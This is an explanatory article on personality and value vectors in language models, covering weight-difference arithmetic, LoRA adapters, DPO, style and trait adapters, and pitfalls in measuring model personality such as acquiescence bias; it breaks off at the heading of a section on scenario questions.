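# Personality and Value Vectors in Language Models: Changing Character by Adding and Subtracting Weights

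## What is a personality or value vector made of weights?

A personality vector is a set of changes to a language model's weights that makes its output show more or less of one trait, such as extraversion. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model computes with. A value vector does the same for a value or preference, such as honesty or brevity. Researchers make both kinds of vector by training a copy of a model until it behaves as intended, then subtracting the original's weights from the copy's. The result, called the weight difference, is a list of numbers, so anyone who has it can double it, reverse its sign, add it to another such list or apply it to a second model without further training. Experiments are needed to find out whether these operations change the model's character in the corresponding way.

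### What "personality" and "value" mean for a model

In this literature, "personality" and "value" describe patterns in a model's output, without implying that it has feelings or an inner life. A model counts as extraverted if its output regularly scores as extraverted on some measure, which may be a questionnaire, a count of certain kinds of words or a rating by another language model. *Persona Cartography* (2026), a study of six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, treats a persona as a recurring pattern of behaviour and describes it by its position on several trait scales.

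The scales usually come from the Big Five, a framework that psychologists built to describe people, also called OCEAN after the initials of its dimensions. These are openness (an imaginative or artistic bent), conscientiousness (being thorough and well organized), extraversion (talking a lot and asserting oneself), agreeableness (kindness and appreciation of others) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry). The descriptions follow *CAPE* (2025), a paper on giving personality tests to language models. A trait score is the average over the test questions for that trait. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) interviewed models using the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and had a GPT model grade the replies from 1 to 5. Calling a model "more extraverted" means only that its score on such a test is higher. An unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored 2.80 for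 extraversion, while a copy they had trained to be extraverted scored 4.48 and a copy trained the other way scored 1.95.

These five dimensions may not be the best ones for language models. *Persona Cartography* uses them partly because they describe humans well, and acknowledges that the dominant traits of models could be different.

The word "value" works the same way. A helpfulness vector moves a model towards answers that a group of people or a scoring program rated as helpful. If longer answers got higher ratings, the vector will probably make the model's answers longer.

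### How training changes the parameters

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most of this computation is multiplication by large tables of numbers, called matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of text, only to predict the next token. This produces a base model, which may respond to a question with more questions because lists of questions are common in written text. Further training produces an instruct model, which follows instructions and refuses some requests.

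Training that starts from an already trained model is fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the trainer supplies prompts $x$ with example answers $y$, and the procedure nudges the parameters so as to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the total log-probability of each token of each answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the example answers are chatty and sociable, such answers become more probable. The formula contains no term for sociability, however, and the model also picks up whatever else the examples have in common.

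A different kind of training uses comparisons, which people often find easier to provide than model answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the older way of using them. Labellers choose between two answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that accounts for their choices, usually on the assumption that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

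$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being preferred to it. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. Let $p(y)$ be the probability of an answer $y$ under the model in training, and $p_0(y)$ its probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the starting point. Then

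$$g(y)=\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round pull hardest. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

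DPO can teach talkativeness by training on pairs of replies to the same message, one talkative and one reserved. In principle, whatever the two replies share largely cancels out, which cannot happen in SFT on talkative replies alone. Even so, Sun and colleagues chose SFT because an earlier study had found it better than DPO at instilling personality. *Persona Cartography* uses both, running DPO first and then SFT.

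### The weight difference and the edit

Write $\theta_{\text{start}}$ for all the parameters of the starting model and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for those of the fine-tuned copy. The weight difference is

$$\varphi=\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{start}},$$

taken entry by entry, and the edit of a model with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\varphi,$$

where the scaling coefficient $\alpha$ is any number the experimenter likes. Suppose the entire model were one 2×2 matrix with rows (1.0, 0.5) and (−0.4, 0.8), and that fine-tuning changed the rows to (1.2, 0.4) and (0.0, 0.6). Then $\varphi$ has rows (0.2, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.2). The table applies it to the starting matrix at several strengths, and also gives the result of multiplying each edited matrix by the input (1, 1), which here just adds up each row.

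| α | First row of θ′ | Second row of θ′ | Output for input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.8, 1.0 | 1.4, 0.2 |
| 0 (start) | 1.0, 0.5 | −0.4, 0.8 | 1.5, 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.1, 0.45 | −0.2, 0.7 | 1.55, 0.5 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 1.2, 0.4 | 0.0, 0.6 | 1.6, 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 | 1.7, 0.8 |

At α = 1, the edit reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, and at 0.5 the weights are halfway between the original model and the fine-tuned one. At 2, the weights move twice as far from the original as they do at 1, and at −1 they move the same distance as at 1 but in the opposite direction. Nobody trained the models at 2 and −1, so training data doesn't guarantee how they behave.

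The contents of $\varphi$ depend on the starting model. Sun and colleagues label the starting weights $\theta_{pre}$, for "pre-trained", but they started from two instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their vectors therefore contain the change from a helpful assistant to, say, an extraverted assistant, but not the earlier change from text predictor to assistant.

A weight vector changes the model's stored parameters, while an activation vector is added to the model's internal signals as it runs and leaves the parameters unchanged. The names are easy to confuse. "Persona vector" usually means an activation vector, as in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) even uses "personality vectors" for directions in activation space.

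### Storing the difference cheaply: LoRA

A full weight difference is as large as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a compact form (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation). For each matrix $W$ that they want to adapt, they leave $W$ untouched and train two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with

$$W+BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. The difference in the example above has rank 1 because it is the column (1, 2) multiplied by the row (0.2, −0.1). Splitting a matrix that small saves no space, but for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 adapter needs 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hu and colleagues cut the file for a fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two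 of the matrices in each layer.

$B$ starts at zero, so $BA$ is zero when training begins and its later value comes entirely from training. A LoRA adapter is therefore already a weight difference, and we don't need to subtract one model's weights from another's to get it. Hu and colleagues already noted that one can add $BA$ to the model's weights, subtract it to recover the original model, and then add a different adapter.

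Arithmetic on adapters is easy to get wrong because it must be done on the product $BA$, not on the two thin matrices separately. Reversing the sign of both thin matrices changes nothing, because $(-B)(-A)=BA$. The sum of two adapters is $B_1A_1+B_2A_2$, but adding the thin matrices before multiplying introduces two cross terms, $B_1A_2$ and $B_2A_1$, that belong to neither adapter. *Persona Cartography* scales and sums the products.

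### From averaging models to task arithmetic

The idea of calculating with entire models grew out of averaging them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace it to two findings from 2018, that paths of low error connect separately trained networks and that averaging snapshots from a single training run gives a network that generalizes better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned many copies of one image model in separate runs with different settings, then averaged the copies parameter by parameter. Their best average scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, against 90.78% for the best single copy.

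The gain is small, and the surprising part is that the average worked at all. Two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so that averaging them mixes unrelated parts. Copies of one parent keep the parent's order. They also stay close together, and Song and Zheng give a bound that shows why closeness helps. For two trained models $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the error of the average exceeds the mean of their two errors by at most

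$$\frac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the error surface curves. The bound concerns a point between two trained models. It offers no guarantee for α = 2 or α = −1, which lie outside them.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) moved from averaging weights to taking differences between them. They called the difference $\varphi$ a "task vector" and tried three operations on it.

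- **Addition.** They fine-tuned an image model separately on eight tasks, among them reading digits and recognizing traffic signs. Adding two of the vectors to the original gave one model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialists, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. The vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which the researchers suspected was the reason for the low interference. (Later methods, TIES and DARE, try to reduce what interference there is.)
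- **Negation.** They trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments until 57% of its output was toxic, and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. Toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.
- **Analogy.** If A is to B as C is to D, then $\varphi_C+(\varphi_B-\varphi_A)$ should serve for D. To judge whether Yelp reviews were favourable without any labelled Yelp reviews, they took a vector for judging Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector for Yelp text and one for Amazon text. In the smallest model, accuracy went from 88.6% to 89.9%, about half of the way to the 91.1% that labelled Yelp data achieved.

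The negation experiment is the closest precedent for the personality work, and it had a good control. A random vector of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the effect came from the direction of the change and not merely from disturbing the parameters. Ilharco and colleagues also acknowledged two limits. The method requires models with identical architecture, and the models in all their experiments shared a starting point. Sun and colleagues used the same formula, replacing the task with a personality trait.

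### Why the effect may be roughly proportional, and when it is not

In the table above the output moves in exact proportion to α. A real model has many layers with non-linear steps between them, and proportionality holds at best approximately. Fix a prompt and let $f(\theta)$ be some output of the model, for instance the score it assigns to a particular next word. For small α, calculus gives

$$f(\theta+\alpha\varphi)\approx f(\theta)+\alpha\,\varphi^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(\theta).$$

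The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ lists how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of $\varphi$ and summing the products gives a fixed number, and the predicted effect is α times that number. Doubling α therefore doubles the effect, a negative α reverses it, and the effects of two vectors add. Trait arithmetic relies on this approximation or on something that behaves like it.

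Two layers are enough to show how it fails. If the edit changes both matrices, their product becomes

$$(W_2+\alpha\Delta_2)(W_1+\alpha\Delta_1)=W_2W_1+\alpha(\Delta_2W_1+W_2\Delta_1)+\alpha^2\Delta_2\Delta_1.$$

Going from α = 0.1 to α = 2 multiplies the middle term by 20 and the last by 400. The last term also has the same sign for α and −α, so subtracting a vector never has exactly the opposite effect of adding it. Trait scores add another nonlinearity because they are on a scale from 1 to 5 and can't rise above 5.

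The straight-line account is incomplete even at ordinary strengths. Fine-tuning usually moves parameters only a little, and several researchers had supposed that α = 1 was still small enough for the approximation to hold. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They replaced the network with its first-order approximation, kept the same eight task vectors and tuned α separately for each version. Adding all eight vectors raised the real network's average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, while the approximation reached 57.1%, a little over a third of the gain. The approximation did better than the real network at subtraction, cutting accuracy on the unwanted task to 14.8%, compared with 24.0%.

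Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs a different property, which they call weight disentanglement: each vector changes the output only on inputs from its own task. In CLIP, this property held well near the starting parameters but broke down as the coefficients rose above 1. The best coefficient was typically below 1. Networks with random parameters lacked the property, which suggests that pre-training creates it.

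This definition of disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, such as photographs of cars for one and handwritten digits for another. Personality traits share inputs, since agreeableness and neuroticism both affect the reply to the same message. Two trait vectors therefore cannot be disentangled in this strict sense, and the good results with image tasks are weak evidence that traits will add as cleanly.

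## How is such a vector extracted, and what does it contain besides the trait?

A fine-tuned model learns everything its training examples have in common, so a vector made from sociable replies may also contain their typical length, their vocabulary and their frequent descriptions of personal feelings. How much the vector contains besides sociability depends on the examples and on whether the trainer contrasts them with examples of the opposite trait.

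### Training on one side of a trait

Sun and colleagues used the simplest method. They took training examples from Big5-Chat, a collection of 100,000 dialogues with 10,000 for each of ten conditions (high openness, low openness, high conscientiousness and so on). For each condition, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three passes through the dialogues, then took the difference between its weights and the original model's. This gave ten vectors, and they made a second set from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run took only about 40 minutes on two A100 graphics processors.

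One might expect the vector for high agreeableness to point away from the vector for low agreeableness. The usual check is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Sun and colleagues found cosines above 0.3 across all ten vectors, opposites included. That is a lot for lists this long: two random directions in a space of eight billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001.

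They attribute the overlap to the dialogues, which they think give every vector common habits of conversation and of expressing feeling, in addition to its own trait. Two of their results fit this explanation. When they subtracted a vector from the original model, some replies fell back on disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. When they compared the internal signals of the original and fine-tuned models layer by layer, the signals differed on personality questions, especially after layer 16, but did not differ significantly on school mathematics problems. The shared part therefore seems to concern talking like a person rather than a general disturbance of the model.

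### What a contrast cancels

We can write any pair of vectors in terms of their average $s$ and half their difference $t$:

$$\varphi_{\text{high}}=s+t,\qquad \varphi_{\text{low}}=s-t.$$

Subtracting one from the other and halving gives

$$\tfrac12(\varphi_{\text{high}}-\varphi_{\text{low}})=t,$$

and the shared part $s$ is gone. Reversing a single vector doesn't achieve this, because $-\varphi_{\text{high}}=-s-t$ takes $s$ out of the model while it reverses the trait.

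Take $s=(3,0)$ and $t=(0,2)$. Then the high vector is (3, 2) and the low vector is (3, −2). Their cosine is 5/13, or 0.38, although their trait parts are exact opposites, and half their difference is (0, 2). In general, when the two vectors have equal length,

$$\cos(\varphi_{\text{high}},\varphi_{\text{low}})=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2-\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert s\rVert^2+\lVert t\rVert^2}.$$

If the opposite vectors of Sun and colleagues are about equally long, a cosine of 0.3 means that $s$ makes up 65% of each vector's squared length and $t$ only 35%, so most of each vector is common to both ends of the trait. They could have computed the half-differences, but they report no test of them.

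The algebra holds for any two vectors, so it doesn't show that $s$ is "conversation" and $t$ is "extraversion". If the extraverted examples are also longer, length is part of $t$. Random effects of the two training runs don't cancel either. $s$ may also contain some of the trait. The extraversion scores in the previous section rose by 1.68 points in one direction and fell by 0.85 in the other, so the average of those two vectors probably leans towards extraversion.

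### Style vectors: contrast after training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, built their vectors by contrast from the start. Their subject is writing style, which is easier to measure than personality. They had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, answer the same 7,000 everyday instructions in two opposite styles, for example concisely and verbosely. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-3B on the concise answers and another on the verbose ones, and took the difference:

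$$\sigma=\theta_{\text{verbose}}-\theta_{\text{concise}}.$$

Both copies started from the same weights, so those weights cancel and $\sigma$ equals $2t$ in the notation above. Adding $\lambda\sigma$ to the concise model gives the concise model at λ = 0 and the verbose model at λ = 1. The researchers tried values from −0.5 to 1.5 and did the same for four other styles.

If control were perfect, the measured style would change linearly with λ. For each style, the table gives the measure, its value in each of the two fine-tuned models, and the typical distance from the straight line as a share of the gap between those two values (the square root of the error that Wang and colleagues report). The last column relates to a transfer test described later.

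| Style and measure | Values at the two ends | Typical miss | Effect kept after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens per answer) | concise 39, verbose 203 | 12% | 123% |
| Word difficulty (syllables per word) | easy 1.38, hard 1.89 | 4% | 76% |
| Sentence complexity (distance between grammatically linked words) | simple 1.97, complex 3.88 | 4% | 51% |
| Sentiment (classifier, 0 to 4) | positive 1.43, negative 2.69 | 12% | 35% |
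| Politeness (classifier, 0 to 3) | polite 1.85, rude 2.07 | 13% | 69% |

These misses are small and include strengths outside the range of the training data. The politeness result is the weakest because the classifier hardly distinguished the polite model from the rude one. The researchers also trained separate pairs of models for mathematics and programming tasks, varying only length, and the misses were 3% for mathematics and 6% for programming.

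Wang and colleagues compared this with three other ways of using the same data. The simplest is to mix the two sets of answers in the desired proportion and train a new model on them. Its average squared error was 1.28, against 0.73 for style vectors (in hundredths of the squared gap). Mixing came closer to a straight line than style vectors did for length, sentiment and politeness in chat, and did worse mainly on mathematics and code. It also needs a new training run for every strength and can't go beyond the two ends. Running both models at once and averaging their internal signals gave an error of 0.67, about as good as style vectors, but took twice as much computation per answer. Averaging only the final word probabilities gave 2.20. Prompts that named a target strength did far worse on four of the five styles, though they were tested with a different model.

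For the transfer test, the researchers added the chat vectors to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Qwen's developers had trained from the same base through a much longer process. The last column of the table compares the effect of one unit of λ on this model with its effect in the original experiment. All five styles moved in the right direction, though most moved less than in the original experiment. On mathematics problems, the vectors for length, word difficulty and sentence complexity kept 38%, 44% and 29% of their effect. Wang and colleagues point out that an instruct model starts somewhere in the middle of each scale, so it has less room to move than a model at one extreme, and that proofs and chat replies are long for different reasons. The English vectors also changed length and complexity in Chinese answers, and the single-style experiments also worked on two Llama models.

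Adding two style vectors at once changed each measure by roughly the sum of their separate effects. But training a model on one style also changed others. The rude model's answers were more negative than the polite model's, with sentiment scores of 2.54 and 1.89, which is half the gap between the negative and positive models. The rude model also used shorter words, averaging 1.30 syllables instead of 1.55. The training answers, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, show nearly the same gaps, even though the researchers had instructed it to avoid varying several styles together. A rudeness vector made this way is therefore partly a vector for negative sentiment and shorter words, and subtracting the polite model can't remove these traits because the polite examples lacked both.

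### Trait adapters: contrast during training

*Persona Cartography* builds the contrast into the training itself. Its procedure is a version of an existing one called Open Character Training:

1. The researchers write a short "constitution" for each adapter. It consists of first-person statements, based on the definitions of the Big Five, to the effect that the model is high (or low) in one trait and does not vary on the other four.
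2. A larger model, the teacher, writes two answers to each prompt, one for the training to prefer and one for it to reject. The usual teacher was GLM-4.5-Air.
3. DPO trains a rank-64 LoRA adapter on these pairs.
4. The model, now in character, writes reflections on itself and holds conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts strengthens the trait and teaches the model to describe itself as having it.

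Each model ends up with ten adapters, an amplifier and a suppressor for every trait. The team tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct most thoroughly and repeated the training on five Qwen and Gemma models. Changing the teacher to DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed how the adapters behaved.

The main departure from Open Character Training is in step 2, where the rejected answer used to come from the model in training. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters. Each training step moves the parameters along

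$$\nabla_\theta\log p(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log p(y_l),$$

multiplied by a positive number that shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. This is the subtraction from before, applied to every pair of answers. If the teacher writes the preferred answer and the student the rejected one, the two differ in trait but also in everything that distinguishes a large model's prose from a small model's. With one author for both, most of that cancels. The researchers report that the change reduced the correlations between traits and helped amplifiers and suppressors to move a trait in opposite directions.

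The weights are consistent with this. In *Persona Cartography*, every amplifier for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a negative cosine with its own suppressor. For the vectors of Sun and colleagues, made from the same starting model by imitation alone, the cosines are all positive. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the two projects also used different data and different ways of storing the change. *Persona Cartography* provides better evidence by comparing versions of its own procedure. With teacher-written pairs, a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, put amplifiers and suppressors on opposite sides of the unmodified model in its first four directions. Versions without those pairs did not produce this arrangement.

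In the same analysis, the researchers found a direction that separates the unmodified model from all ten adapters, and they wondered whether it was a bias that the procedure adds to every adapter. The geometry alone doesn't support that reading, because ten vectors with nothing in common can give the same result. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, a principal component analysis of those ten points and the origin shows the least variation along the sum of all ten, and that direction separates them cleanly from the origin. The direction may therefore consist of the traits themselves, which would also explain why the adapters lost their traits when the researchers moved them along it in the hope of improving them.

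The control adapter is a better test of what the procedure adds. The team trained it in the same way, but with a constitution that instructs the model not to vary on any of the five traits. It changed how much frustration Gemma expressed over impossible puzzles, and it raised Llama's rate of needless apologies almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. If the procedure added nothing of its own, the adapter would have had neither effect. The researchers suggest that an instruction not to vary may itself produce a recognizable manner, or that some other part of the procedure may be responsible. Until someone separates the two, the control adapter is only a rough estimate of the shared part $s$. Still, its effects mean that comparing a trait adapter with the untouched model overstates how much of the change is due to the trait.

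### How much room a trait needs

A rank-64 adapter has far more capacity than a trait seems to require. The *Persona Cartography* team reduced the rank of their trained adapters and found that the trait effects and the models' general performance held up even at rank 1. At that rank, the change to each matrix is one column $b$ times one row $a$, so an input $x$ produces the extra output

$$b\,(a\cdot x).$$

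The adapter measures how far the input lies along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another.

Even at rank 1, a trait can be spread across the model, since every adapted matrix has its own $a$ and $b$. Results from a project with many more adapters, indexed in *Weight-space geometry*, suggest that it is spread widely. A classifier given only the change to one matrix identified the adapter's Big Five trait 64% of the time, averaged over the 248 matrices the adapters change, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 76% when all 248 matrices were used together.

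### The arrangement of 134 trait adapters

That project is the largest attempt so far to map traits in weight space. Its main account, *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space*, is a draft dated 8 September 2026 with several results marked as pending, and no published version appears to exist as of early October. A later audit, described on the companion page *Behaviour*, found that the project's steering strengths were half of what the draft states. That error doesn't affect the positions of the adapters, which the findings below mainly concern, but no outside reviewer seems to have checked those findings.

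The team trained one adapter for each of 134 adjectives on Qwen3.5-4B. A hundred of the adjectives come from a standard list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, with 20 for each Big Five trait, covering both ends of the trait. The training method follows *Persona Cartography*. A teacher model writes both the preferred and the rejected answer, and it writes the rejected one as a character with the opposite trait. All adapters were trained on the same 445 prompts and started from the same random initialization.

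The random numbers an adapter starts from affect its cosines with other adapters. In a LoRA adapter $BA$, the matrix $A$ starts out random, and in this project it moved by only 1.5% of its length during the first stage of training. Each adapter can therefore change the weights only within the small subspace set by its starting $A$. When the team retrained 40 traits from different random numbers, the old and new adapters for the same trait had a cosine of just 0.018. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional space overlap by 64/2,560, or 0.025, so we should expect a cosine near that even if both adapters learned the same trait. Among the 134 original adapters, each retrained adapter was still closest to its own original, and the pattern of cosines between traits was almost identical in the two sets. A low cosine between adapters with different starting numbers therefore doesn't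 show that they contain different things.

Within the main set, adjectives for the same end of a trait had an average cosine of 0.24, and adjectives for opposite ends −0.08. The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that account for the similarities. Each adapter's loading on a factor measures how strongly the adapter depends on that factor. To compare a factor with the Big Five, the team computed a congruence, a kind of cosine between the factor's loadings and the pattern expected from the Big Five.

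| Factor in the weights | Nearest Big Five trait | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability (low neuroticism) | 0.41 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 |

Psychologists usually want at least 0.85 before they call two factors a fair match, and none of these comes close, so the resemblance is only loose. The adapters separate timid withdrawal from excitement, whereas the Big Five separates introversion from anxiety. The number of factors was also partly a choice. One standard criterion retained nine, but the team extracted five because that was the hypothesis.

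Two sets of control adapters help show where the structure comes from. For the shuffled set, the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs, so that the two halves pushed in opposite directions. Factor analysis found no factors in these adapters, which rules out the prompts, the shared starting numbers and the training procedure as the source. For the permuted set, the team kept each trait's pairs intact but labelled them with another trait's name. These adapters had just as much structure, with eight factors, but it matched the Big Five no better than chance. When the team relabelled each adapter by its training data, they recovered the original factors with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00.

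The permuted result is less informative than it sounds, because training on the same data should give nearly the same adapters whatever the files are named. It does show that a richly structured set of adapters won't match the Big Five by luck. *Geometry*, another companion page, therefore uses the permuted set as the hard control. It reports that no principal components stand out above that set, whereas eleven stand out above the shuffled set.

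Neither control shows whether the factors reflect how Qwen represents character or how the teacher writes about it. A teacher trained on much human prose will make "kind" and "warm" characters sound alike, and any model trained to imitate them will end up with similar adapters for both. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the project's record of an earlier attempt, sums up its deciding test in the heading "weights do not beat text", which apparently means that the training texts alone revealed the pattern about as well as the adapters did.

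A comparison with prompting gives some evidence on the other side. The team gave the unmodified Qwen each constitution as a prompt and recorded how its internal signals shifted. The shifts from the prompt and the adapter had a cosine of 0.60 when the trait was the same and 0.34 when it differed. Sun and colleagues had earlier reported cosines above 0.90 between a prompted model and a fine-tuned one, and concluded that personality vectors bring out traits the model already represents. But they compared whole signals, which are similar for any two versions of a model that read the same question. The draft's comparison is more informative because it removes the baseline and includes mismatched traits. The 0.34 for mismatched traits measures what all the traits have in common. The prompts and the adapters are based on the same constitutions, though, so the agreement may partly come from the constitutions'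 wording.

### What the second stage adds to every adapter

The 134 adapters also went through the self-reflection stage, separately from the DPO stage, so we can see what each stage contributes. In the self-reflection stage, the team fine-tuned on 12,000 transcripts of the model reflecting and conversing in character. Unlike DPO, this stage has no rejected answers, so features of the transcripts that are unrelated to the trait don't cancel out.

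The resulting adapters share a direction. Each has a cosine of about 0.39 with it, so it accounts for about 15% of each adapter's squared length (0.39² ≈ 0.15). The corresponding figure for the DPO stage is 8%, and it varies much more between traits. Adapters for opposite adjectives had a cosine of −0.08 with each other after DPO, but +0.12 in the second stage. Two adapters that shared only this direction would have a cosine of about 0.15, half the lowest cosine between any two of Sun and colleagues' vectors. Training on ready-made dialogues seems to have given those vectors an even larger shared component.

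*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* then tests the effect of adding the common direction to the original model. The model's answers changed from advice to the user, such as a list of options for a message, to first-person narration about a tug in the chest. The share of answers in character and in the first person rose from 0 to 46%. A mixture of the same adapters with half of the signs reversed, which cancels the common part, had no such effect. The direction therefore encodes a manner of speaking rather than a particular trait. The average of the DPO adapters produced the same manner at half the weight, so preference training doesn't eliminate it entirely.

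After the team removed the common direction, the remaining differences between second-stage adapters were small, but their arrangement still correlated at 0.81 with the arrangement after DPO. So the traits are present in both stages, and the second stage mostly adds a habit of speaking as a particular character. When the team merged the two stages, as the recipe prescribes, the merged adapters kept the DPO arrangement almost exactly but changed behaviour more than DPO alone for eight of the ten trait directions.

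It is still unclear whether this habit comes from training on characters or from training on any text that the model wrote itself. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a relevant review of an AI-written paper on persona vectors in weight space. The reviewer, a researcher, objected that random directions are not a sufficient control and asked for a weight difference from fine-tuning on general instruction data. The shuffled and permuted adapters don't meet that request, because both use examples about traits. The draft's pending experiments include five second-stage runs without any trait, which would come closer.

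## How do researchers tell that a model's personality has changed?

Most of the trait scores in the sections above come from one language model rating another's text. Researchers also use questionnaires, scenario tests and word counts. These methods can give different results for the same model, so a vector may look strong on one and weak on another.

### Interviews

People normally fill in the Big Five Inventory by rating statements about themselves from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Language models often rate themselves unreliably, so Sun and colleagues interviewed them instead, with questions such as "Do you worry a lot?" The researchers then gave GPT-4o each reply and an explanation of the trait, and GPT-4o scored the reply from 1 (trait absent) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (trait strong).

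To check GPT-4o's scores, researchers trained ten people in a workshop and had them score 400 of the same responses. The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 on average, and with GPT-4o's at 0.92. GPT-4o evidently scores such responses much as people do. But the correlation would be the same if GPT-4o scored every response half a point too high. It would also be high if most of the 400 responses came from models with extreme traits, which are easy to tell apart.

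The interview instructions also told the model to imagine being a real person. The scores therefore describe a character the model plays on request, which may differ from how the model behaves with ordinary users.

### How saying yes can look like a trait

It takes less work to show the model the statements and have it pick the ratings. Some statements are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement counts against the trait, so the scorer replaces a rating of $x$ with $6-x$. The table shows two neuroticism items, one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed, for models that answer honestly and for models that agree strongly with everything.

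| Model | "I worry a lot" | "I am relaxed and handle stress well" | Second item after reversal | Neuroticism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, honest | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Calm, agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Anxious, honest | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Anxious, agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Acquiescence is psychologists' term for this habit of agreeing with items whatever they say. It pulls both scores to the middle, so the calm model looks a point more neurotic and the anxious model a point less. Instruct models usually score below the middle on neuroticism, so one that starts agreeing more will look more anxious. The real neuroticism scale adds to this effect because agreement raises the score on five of its eight items. A model that agrees completely with all eight scores 3.5, above the midpoint of 3.

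The project that trained 134 trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B found a strong bias toward agreement. *Behaviour* reports that the unmodified model's ratings averaged 4.00 over the whole inventory, with averages of 4.64 on the 28 forward items and 2.88 on the 16 reverse-keyed items. The overall average is above the neutral 3 partly because there are more forward items, which a model with mostly high traits should agree with. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers the average to 3.76, still well above neutral. *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* reports that an adapter's overall agreement predicts its neuroticism score at r = 0.72, so agreement alone accounts for about half of the variation in those scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

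According to the same draft, the inventory separates adapters for the high and low ends of a trait on only two of the five traits. Even this may overstate the result, because only one of the two differences passes the usual 5% significance test. *Behaviour* lists differences of 0.047 for extraversion (p = 0.011) and 0.042 for conscientiousness (p = 0.062), on a scale from 0 to 1. On openness and agreeableness, the low-end adapters scored slightly higher than the high-end ones.

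These figures come from one small model and an unpublished project. Anthropic's model Claude compiled the project's record, the persona-curvature wiki (2026), from the project's files. The team did check its version of the questionnaire against the UK AI Security Institute's software, and the answers matched on the two conditions it tried. Sun and colleagues' interviews are probably less exposed to yes-saying because the model has to explain its answers, though a model that opens every explanation with "yes" could still mislead the scorer.

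### Scenario questions

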